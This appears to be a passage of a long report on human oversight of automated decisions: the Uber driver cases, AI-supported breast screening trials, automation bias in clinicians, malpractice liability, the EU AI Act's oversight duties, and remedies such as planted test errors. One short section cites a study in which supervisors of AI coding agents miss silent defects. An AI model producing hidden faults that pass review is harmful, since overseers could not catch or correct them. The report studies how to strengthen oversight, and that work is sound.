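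### Whether the reviewer changes anything

That older law includes the EU's general data protection rules, which restrict the use of software alone to make decisions that seriously affect someone. Drivers used them against Uber after the company closed their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber replied that people had made the decisions. Its software flagged suspicious trips, and at least two members of a risk team in Kraków had to agree before the company closed an account.

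In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted this explanation. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it, finding that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side.

The case shows that two courts can look at the same reviewers and reach opposite conclusions, depending largely on how much proof they demand. It does not show how often the reviewers in Kraków disagreed with the software. They may have saved many accounts, but drivers whose accounts stayed open had no reason to sue. A second reviewer who must agree with the first adds little protection if both see only what the software flagged.

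Platforms could provide better evidence by recording how often reviewers overturn a decision, how long they spend on each case, and what they check besides the software's output. They could publish these records in the directive's two-yearly evaluation. A low rate of reversals would be ambiguous, as a low human share is in Douer and Meyer's model. The courier's case would be a fairer test, because a reviewer would have to open the port's records to confirm that the gate was closed, as he said.

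## Medical detection and the clinician who signs off

Medicine has unusually good evidence on what a person adds to a machine's verdict, because doctors can often check later whether the verdict was right. A breast screening programme usually finds out within about two years which of the women it sent home had cancer, whereas a delivery platform may never learn whether a courier it dismissed was unreliable. Much of the medical evidence comes from radiologists, who read X-rays and other scans and sign the report.

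Breast screening relies on X-rays called mammograms. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each set, but several countries have too few breast radiologists to keep this up, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* explains. If the readers find a case difficult, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Programmes can hand some of this reading to AI in at least four ways.

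### Four ways to divide the reading

In the first arrangement, AI prompts the radiologist by marking suspicious spots on the image, and the radiologist decides what they mean. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in Korea's national programme, where a single radiologist reads each examination, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with such software and 5.01 without it. A radiologist who studies the image before seeing the marks at least forms their own opinion first.

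AI can also be a second reader, in place of one of the two radiologists. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD tested this. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the radiologists did not see the software's results, and how any examination above a preset score went to the consensus meeting even if no radiologist had picked it out. One radiologist and the software together found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists.

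With triage, the software scores every examination before anyone reads it, and the score determines whether one radiologist looks or two.

Finally, the software can clear normal images without a radiologist ever seeing them. ScreenTrustCAD offers some support for this too, because the software's own selections led to only about 2% fewer cancers being found than the selections of two radiologists, a difference that could be chance. But two radiologists also read every examination in that trial, so no woman depended on the software alone. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

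| Arrangement | What the radiologist sees first | Who decides | Whom a patient would probably sue over a missed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The image, with or without the marks | Radiologist | Radiologist or employer |
| Second reader | The image alone | Radiologist and software separately, then a consensus meeting | Radiologist or employer |
| Triage | A risk score, then the image | Software on the number of readers, radiologists on recall | Radiologist or employer, and perhaps whoever set the cut-off |
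| Sole reader of normal cases | Nothing, if the software clears the image | Software, for the cases it clears | Hospital or screening programme, and perhaps the software's maker |

In the first three arrangements, a lawsuit would probably start with the radiologist, although the radiologist's influence over the decision differs a good deal among them. Under triage, a radiologist who reads alone did not choose to work without a colleague. Makers of advisory software have had some protection. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, found that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable because the final decision remained with the doctor.

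### The Swedish trial

The largest test of triage is the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% or so, and radiologists were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

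The radiologists saw the score from the start, but the marks on the image were hidden by default, and the radiologists were supposed to turn them on at the end of the reading. The trial therefore combined triage with a late prompt, and its results cannot show how much each contributed.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
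| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. That is a very good result, and the random assignment makes it hard to attribute to other differences between the groups.

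Data on interval cancers, which are found between screenings, took longer to collect. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, and a programme that missed dangerous tumours would probably have more of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result met that standard because the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers. The trial did record that reduction, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

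AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at the next routine screening, and finding them early may still have spared women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of early tumour, which is reassuring, but only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

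The trial used one company's software and one make of X-ray machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening. Results from routine use elsewhere are in the same direction, though they come from weaker comparisons. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false alarms fell. It also reports that German radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI, compared with 5.7 without it.

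### What a second look is worth

Imagine a programme that screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer. The software flags 10,000 women, including 540 with cancer, and clears the other 90,000, missing 60 cancers. For simplicity, suppose that radiologists find every cancer the software flagged and that one radiologist also reads every image it cleared.

If that radiologist judges the images independently and spots half of the missed cancers, the reading catches 30 of them. If the word "clear" on the screen makes the radiologist less watchful, so that they spot only a fifth, it catches 12. The software, the staff and the human signature on every report are the same in both cases, but 18 more women have an undetected cancer in the second.

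The radiologist would have trouble noticing the difference too. Only one cleared image in 1,500 shows a cancer, so someone who reads 5,000 of them a year will see about ten cancers in three years. They will find about five of these if they judge the images independently, or two if they are swayed by the clearance. These numbers are too small to tell whether one radiologist's attention has slipped, but the programme can find out by combining the results of many radiologists or by slipping old images with known cancers into the pile.

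The example also shows why some people want software to read normal cases without a radiologist. A radiologist who judges independently reads 3,000 cleared images for each cancer caught that the software missed, while one swayed by the software reads 7,500. If a programme can't get radiologists to judge independently, their time might save more lives elsewhere, perhaps on the flagged images, where cancer is far more common.

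Hernström and colleagues explain that they showed radiologists in the Swedish trial the software's risk score to introduce a "beneficial bias". Knowing the score should help radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring examinations and overlook fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. The results suggest that this approach was worthwhile overall. But the single radiologist who read a low-risk image gave a less independent opinion than a reader in ordinary double reading, so that reading gave less protection to a woman whose cancer the software had underrated.

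### Following wrong advice

A laboratory test with knee scans gives a clearer view of automation bias. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 scans and judged whether a ligament that steadies the knee had torn. They did this twice, two weeks apart, once with AI and once without, and the order of the two rounds was random.

The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. They still made 290 errors with AI. In 132 of these (45.5%), a clinician who had been right without AI gave a wrong answer when the software was wrong. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias.

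This percentage sounds worse than it is because AI had removed most of the other errors. Without AI, the clinicians made about 1,020 errors. With it, they corrected 833 wrong answers and changed 132 right ones to wrong, so it helped about six times as often as it misled them. When clinicians had been right on their own and the software was wrong, they resisted its advice roughly three times in four. Some of the 132 errors may be ordinary inconsistency rather than automation bias, because clinicians occasionally went from right to wrong even when the software was right.

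The clinicians had seen examples of the AI's mistakes beforehand and a warning not to rely on it completely. The bias affected specialists as well as trainees. When the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, none thought the AI had misled them. A hospital therefore cannot rely on its doctors to report how much the AI sways them.

Most of the trouble came when the software was unsure. In part of the middle range of its output, clinicians were less accurate with its advice than without it. The researchers propose hiding the advice in the range where it is more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them, and estimate that this would remove 41.7% of the automation bias. They calculated this from the existing answers and did not try it on anyone, but a hospital could test it cheaply.

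These clinicians almost always accepted the software's correction when it was right and their own unaided diagnosis had been wrong. The students in Douer and Meyer's experiments, by contrast, relied too little on a machine that performed better than they did. This difference may be partly because the clinicians saw how confident the software was in each diagnosis, while the students saw only a red or green light.

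### Whether doctors lose the skill

A doctor who can overrule software today may be less able to after relying on it for a year. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centres. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the live video. The researchers measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

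Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they used AI only on some days, and on the days without it they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The researchers conclude that regular use of AI may have weakened the doctors' ability to manage without it.

The study was the first to offer real-world data that might point to such a loss, as the computer scientist Catherine Menon observed in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. But the study compared two periods, and more than the software changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier or more tired doctors might find fewer growths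 whatever equipment they use.

Another of the study's results supports this doubt. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also lower than before AI arrived. Lost skill could be the whole explanation only if the software were too weak to make up for it. That is possible. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* explains that early trials of this software were encouraging, but more recent studies of ordinary practice have questioned its benefit. Heavier workloads, or patients with fewer growths, would explain both figures more simply.

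The Swedish radiologists, by contrast, may have improved. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than double reading in the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software. That is a different skill from working without AI, which the Polish study measured and which a hospital needs when the software fails. A hospital might therefore reasonably schedule some sessions without AI and track what the doctors find.

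### Who sets the threshold

Detection software usually produces a score, and somebody has to decide which scores count as suspicious. The software in the invented programme could use any of these thresholds:

| Women flagged | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 510 | 90 | 4,490 |
| 10,000 | 540 | 60 | 9,460 |
| 20,000 | 570 | 30 | 19,430 |

Increasing the number of flags from 5,000 to 10,000 catches 30 more cancers, with about 166 extra false alarms for each. Increasing it to 20,000 catches another 30, with about 332 extra false alarms for each. No calculation can establish where to stop, because someone has to judge how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, much as a council has to decide what a pedestrian's time is worth at a junction.

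The right threshold also depends on what happens after the software flags an image. If a false alarm takes a radiologist one more minute to check, 332 false alarms may be acceptable to find one cancer. If every flag led directly to a recall, 332 healthy women would spend days worrying, and some would have a needle biopsy. A programme that lets software clear images without a radiologist should set its threshold more cautiously than one in which a radiologist looks at every image.

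Several parties help decide which examinations get a second reader. In the Swedish trial, the software's maker had calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations in each score group, and the researchers decided that a second radiologist would read those that scored 10. Only 7.2% of the women received a 10, so nearly 1,500 fewer had a second reader than the calibration implied, though nobody had decided on that reduction.

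A software update can shift the threshold as well. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. This is an improvement, but a programme that kept the same cut-off after the update would select different women.

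The radiologist who signs the report seldom has any say in the threshold at which the software flags a scan. A screening programme could make the threshold easier to question by publishing it, along with the expected numbers of missed cancers and false alarms and the name of the committee that approved it. The programme could also require that committee to approve the threshold again after each software update.

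### What jurors think of a doctor who disagrees

In a study published in June 2025, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient, who then sued. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that just over 56% of these mock jurors sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, 50% when AI had missed the bleed too, and nearly 75% when AI had found it.

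Information about the AI's mistakes helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed and the jurors learned how often its negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often assume AI is always right, and that learning otherwise gives them more sympathy for doctors who contradict it.

The same research team later tested whether the order of work matters. All 282 participants read that AI had flagged the scan and that the radiologist had found no bleeding. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it once before seeing the flag and again afterwards. The patient was just as badly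 hurt in both versions, so the jurors were probably giving the radiologist credit for taking care. Reading the scan both before and after the flag is safer for the radiologist and also gives the patient an opinion formed before the software could influence it, but it takes more time.

These results give radiologists a reason to agree with AI when it flags a problem. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and turns out to be wrong, the flag becomes evidence in court. If the radiologist gives in to a false alarm, the patient faces extra tests and worry, but nobody is likely to sue. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists face biases that discourage them from disagreeing with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

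The Swedish trial suggests how much such caution could increase recalls. Its software flagged 655 women as extra high risk, and radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. If fear of lawsuits had kept the radiologists from dismissing any, they would have recalled about 400 more women, raising total recalls by 36%. The low number of false alarms, one of the method's main attractions, depended on doctors feeling free to disagree with the software.

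A dismissed flag can also look worse in hindsight than it should. In the Norwegian study, about 45% of interval cancers had received the top score at the earlier screening. If a programme had used this software, nearly half of the women with such cancers could point to a warning, but so could a great many women who never had cancer. A British trial of AI for chest X-rays, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, found cancers in people whose AI flag a reader had dismissed, but its researchers knew of only a few cases where a review had found a definite error by the reader.

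Many countries do not use juries in malpractice cases. German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, therefore presented one case to 248 German physicians as well as 1,202 American and 1,358 German members of the public. In the case, a cancer patient was harmed after chemotherapy, and participants rated how reasonable the doctor's choice of dose had been on a scale from 1 to 7.

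| Dose given | AI's advice | American public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For the same dose, every group rated the doctor lower for going against the AI, though two of the six differences are small enough to be due to chance. Physicians were the most lenient overall, but the AI's support mattered a good deal to them when the doctor departed from standard treatment. The effects are modest, less than one point on a seven-point scale.

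In all these experiments, people read a short description and answered alone. Real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with one another, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. But doctors and their insurers act on what they expect a court to do, so the incentive could affect how doctors treat patients even if few cases reach a verdict.

### Tools that work without a clinician's signature

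In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised software called IDx-DR to detect diabetic eye disease by itself. Staff at a family doctor's clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. No specialist checks the photographs. The software's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability for its diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance.

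The American Medical Association adopted the same principle in 2019, arguing that the makers of autonomous tools are best placed to manage the risk of misdiagnosis and must accept liability for it. This seems right. In the trial that led to its authorisation, IDx-DR detected about 87% of patients with the disease, so its maker knows roughly how many errors to expect and can insure against them. The clinic still has to use the software on suitable patients, take usable photographs and make sure anyone referred gets an appointment.

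The principle has a loophole because it applies only to tools that their makers describe as autonomous. A company that calls its product an aid can leave the liability with the doctor, even if doctors follow its advice almost every time. Regulators could look at how clinicians use a tool as well as its label, perhaps by requiring hospitals to report how often clinicians overrule it.

Regulators have mostly been more cautious about letting software read scans alone. The FDA's category for radiology triage software covers tools that alert doctors to urgent scans but do not remove any scan from the queue. American mammography rules require a qualified physician to interpret every examination. Germany's screening programme requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, so a German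 clinic could not simply adopt the Swedish method. In 2025, the British government announced a trial of AI in breast screening with nearly 700,000 women. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in breast screening. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk medical AI to design it so that its overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, though the knee study suggests that awareness alone may not protect them.

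American regulators let software clear a diabetic patient's eyes but not a woman's mammogram. The two cases differ in the care patients would get without the software. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly visit to an eye specialist, so a test at the family doctor's clinic often reaches someone who would otherwise have no examination. A woman who has a mammogram already has a radiologist to read it, so a programme that removed the radiologist would have to show that she was no worse off.

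## Whether human overseers catch machine errors

In both cancer screening and benefits decisions, European law will rely on a person who watches the software and can overrule it. Unlike a screening programme, which can eventually count the cancers its radiologists missed, a benefits office seldom learns which of its refusals were wrong. How much protection the overseer gives depends on how often they notice the software's mistakes, and outside medicine the evidence on this is mostly discouraging.

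### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk AI. This legal category covers a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and essential public services, and AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider has to supply it in a form that lets overseers do five things, according to the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 14*:

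- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- bring the system to a safe stop

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk. Otherwise it may organise its staff as it likes, and the article sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. The Act is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though lawmakers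 can exempt the police and border authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that they were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment has postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some public bodies may have longer. The *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain systems that public authorities use.

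The duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider, the party least able to do much about it. A provider can put a warning in the manual but cannot control an official's caseload. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier similarly argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Enforcement will also be difficult. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether a person's oversight is effective.

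### Approving everything or being able to intervene

A city office might use software to decide 500 housing benefit applications a day. In one arrangement, no decision takes effect until an official called Maria clicks "approve". In another, the decision letters go out every evening unless Maria stops them, and she spends the day looking for decisions that seem wrong.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that a human on the loop may protect applicants better than a human in the loop, although most people would probably feel safer with the latter. They compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch that can redirect a running process. A rule that requires a human in the loop only establishes that somebody was present. Maria could satisfy it by clicking 500 times without reading anything. She would also be part of the process she was supposed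 to check, with a queue behind her and every reason to keep it moving. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for somebody with the preparation and position to monitor the system, intervene, and so substantially reduce its risks.

The argument usefully challenges the idea that more clicks mean more control, but it compares a well-designed off switch with a badly designed approval step. If the official responsible is off sick, only a required approval stops the letters from going out. Baum and Laux acknowledge that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they watch a process without taking part in it. An office might therefore require approval for decisions that are hard to undo, such as an eviction, and rely on the off switch for small ones that it can correct the following week.

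### Professionals and biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether professionals correct software that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of an investment to return to a lender, as a stand-in for creditworthiness.

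The researchers then trained two versions of software to predict how each applicant had performed. The version they called generic used gender and nationality, among other facts, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The version they called fair left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. They earned more if the person they chose had performed well. 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair software and 477 had the generic software. The researchers warned those with the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

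Professionals who worked alone favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair software no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias did not shrink. Those with the generic software discriminated against women and Italians, so the software reversed the gender bias despite the warning.

Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair version than the discriminatory one. Most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice, but they ignored it so often that, as a group, they earned no more with the software than without it. They still followed it often enough for its bias to affect their choices.

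The experiment used adding up numbers as a crude substitute for doing a job, and real recruiters know more about a candidate than six facts on a screen. But it suggests that even with better information about each candidate, somebody who reviews cases one at a time is badly placed to see discrimination. Choosing a man over a woman may be reasonable in any one pair, and discrimination shows up only across many decisions. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants also made it clear that they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The centre's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), therefore recommends that organisations monitor the outcomes of decisions as well as giving individuals the power to override.

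### What happens when people and AI decide together

Before the AI Act existed, Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, final version 2022). He argued that the policies assumed, without good evidence, that people could oversee algorithms. In his view, such policies may do harm by letting agencies adopt flawed software and then avoid answering for the results. An experiment he ran with Yiling Chen in 2019 supports the concern. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people read the case files of defendants awaiting trial, and in some conditions seeing a risk score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

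Green proposed making institutions responsible for oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its overseers could do what it expected of them. The public would review and approve the justification before the agency adopted the algorithm.

Two years after the final version, a large review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), gave his doubts more support. It pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and measured differences in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

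| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of these experiments illustrate the last two rows. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. If so, oversight works best where the overseer alone would do the job better than the software, which is also where a city has the least reason to buy it.

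The same three researchers have since automated their review, so that AI agents search for new studies and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People again did better with AI than without it (+0.53), and the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The results also suggest that people and AI do better when they handle different parts of a task, though this pattern might have other causes.

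Neither review counted how often people caught a machine's errors, and many of the experiments had little to do with oversight. An average can also hide the value of an overseer who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse but prevents one disaster a year. Still, the reviews undermine the common assumption that adding a person to good software improves its decisions.

### What overseers overlook

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 programmers supervised AI agents that wrote code. Some of the code contained silent defects, meaning faults that raise no error message. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the fault. Their success at finding defects varied a good deal from task to task, while their confidence stayed about the same. A manager would therefore have learned very little about whether they were catching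 defects from how busy or confident they seemed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that they believed an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

People sometimes catch serious mistakes. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services, with a focus on children with special educational needs. One interviewee described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. She read the summary and found that it "called out something completely different". If she had not read it, the person assessed might not have received the right care plan.

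This is a second-hand account of a single case, and nobody knows how many wrong summaries other staff have accepted. The interviewees said that councils rarely discuss error rates or near misses when they talk about AI. They also described a "liability mismatch", in which the person formally responsible for oversight lacks the authority or ability to act. This social worker probably succeeded because she could compare the summary with the assessment itself and discard the summary without asking anyone.

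### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four general conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce a system's risks.

Maria must be able to stop a letter or reverse a decision. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an office that routinely ignores objections.

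An overseer needs to know enough about the case and the software to recognise an error and choose a remedy. The Dutch officials who saw a fraud score without the reasons for it lacked this knowledge. Automation can also erode such knowledge over time. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, from a research project in eight European countries, reports that many caseworkers are losing knowledge of their own field while taking on extra tasks and stress.

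Overseers need what Sterz and colleagues call self-control, which includes being able to concentrate and to carry out what they have decided. If a job is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it, the fault lies with whoever designed the job.

Maria must want to prevent wrong decisions. If her bonus depends on clearing the queue, she has a reason not to look for them.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with suitable motives. If Maria lacks the power, the information or the chance to concentrate, she is a poor safeguard and the wrong person for her employer to blame. Overseers may sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and saw a weaker link between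 themselves and the crash.

### Fifty-eight seconds for each decision

Suppose five of the 500 daily decisions in Maria's office are wrong. If she looks at every decision and works eight hours without a break, she has just under 58 seconds for each. She could approve everything unread and still be right 99% of the time.

In this hypothetical example, she spots two of the five errors at this speed and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions. With six minutes per case, she would make no mistakes and could check 80 cases a day.

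| Arrangement | Cases checked | Errors caught, of 5 | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Maria skims everything | 500 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Maria checks 80 at random | 80 | 0.8 on average | 0 | 4.2 |
| Maria checks the 80 most doubtful | 80 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Seven reviewers check everything | 500 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Skimming is the only way for one salaried reviewer to see every decision, but it leaves more wrong decisions than having no reviewer. At this speed, Maria would correct more errors than she introduced only if she wrongly overturned fewer than about one in 250 correct decisions. But this count treats all errors alike. If her mistakes were payments to people slightly over the income limit, the city might accept them in order to help two families whom the software had wrongly refused.

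Checking only the 80 most doubtful cases is efficient only if somebody knows which cases are doubtful. I assumed four of the five errors would be among those 80. If the software doesn't flag its errors as doubtful, all five may be among the other 420, which Maria will never see. The office could guard against this by having her spend part of the day on cases chosen at random.

### Remedies

Overseers could record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which would give the office an independent opinion to compare with the software's. The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses slow, deliberate thinking as a way to counter automation bias, and studies of radiologists give some reasons to read the scan before seeing the software's result. But judging a case from scratch takes about as long as it did before the software, so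 most offices could do this only for a sample of cases.

Planted test errors would show what share of errors an overseer misses. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. If the office added ten known errors a day to Maria's queue, it would plant 200 in 20 working days. Suppose she found 80 of them, or 40%, along with 40 real errors. If the real ones were equally hard to spot, there were probably about 100, and she missed about 60. No other record in the office would show those 60. The test would take her about ten minutes a day, and somebody would have to make sure that no planted decision reached an applicant.

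*Looks Fine to Me* shows that overseers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they catch errors, which makes testing them more important. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the law should require such tests. It cites an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's bad advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. However, tests that use planted errors can only cover the kinds of mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

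The 58-second figure implies a limit on caseload. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 students' answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many of them went through the tests one by one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. These were workshops about designing better screens, so they do not establish how many cases are too many. A city could find its own limit by planting errors at different workloads and seeing where the detection rate starts to fall.

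Offices can also let the software decide cases where its uncertainty is low and pass the rest to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software produces a short list of answers that contains the right one with a known probability. If the list has only one answer, the decision goes ahead. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. On certain tasks, people who had to choose from the list were more accurate. This method lets people concentrate on the cases that need attention, but nobody checks a case in which the only answer listed is wrong.

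Overseers need protection when they disagree with the machine, because slowing down the queue may annoy the people who decide on promotions. The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority, but unlike the EU's rules on platform work, its Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly forbid punishing them for using it. The professionals interviewed in the Commission's experiment were unwilling to challenge their organisation's guidelines, which suggests why this protection matters. Unlimited discretion is also risky, because some professionals in the experiment overruled the fair software to suit their own prejudices. Gaudeul and colleagues propose giving overseers guidance on when to override, a way to justify each override, and regular information about their own performance and biases. Written reasons would take Maria a few minutes per override, which is manageable if she overturns four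 decisions a day.

Publishing override rates would give outsiders something to question, but the rate alone can mislead. When Maria skims every case, she overturns seven decisions a day, five of them wrongly. When she checks the 80 most doubtful cases, she overturns four, all rightly. A newspaper comparing the two rates might conclude that she had become less vigilant. Override targets would be worse, because she could meet one by overturning decisions at random. The office should therefore publish the rate with the share of planted errors she found and the share of her overrides that a second reviewer upheld.

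If a city could afford only one of these remedies, planted errors would be a sensible choice, because they would also show whether the others worked.

### Does "human in the loop" mislead the public?

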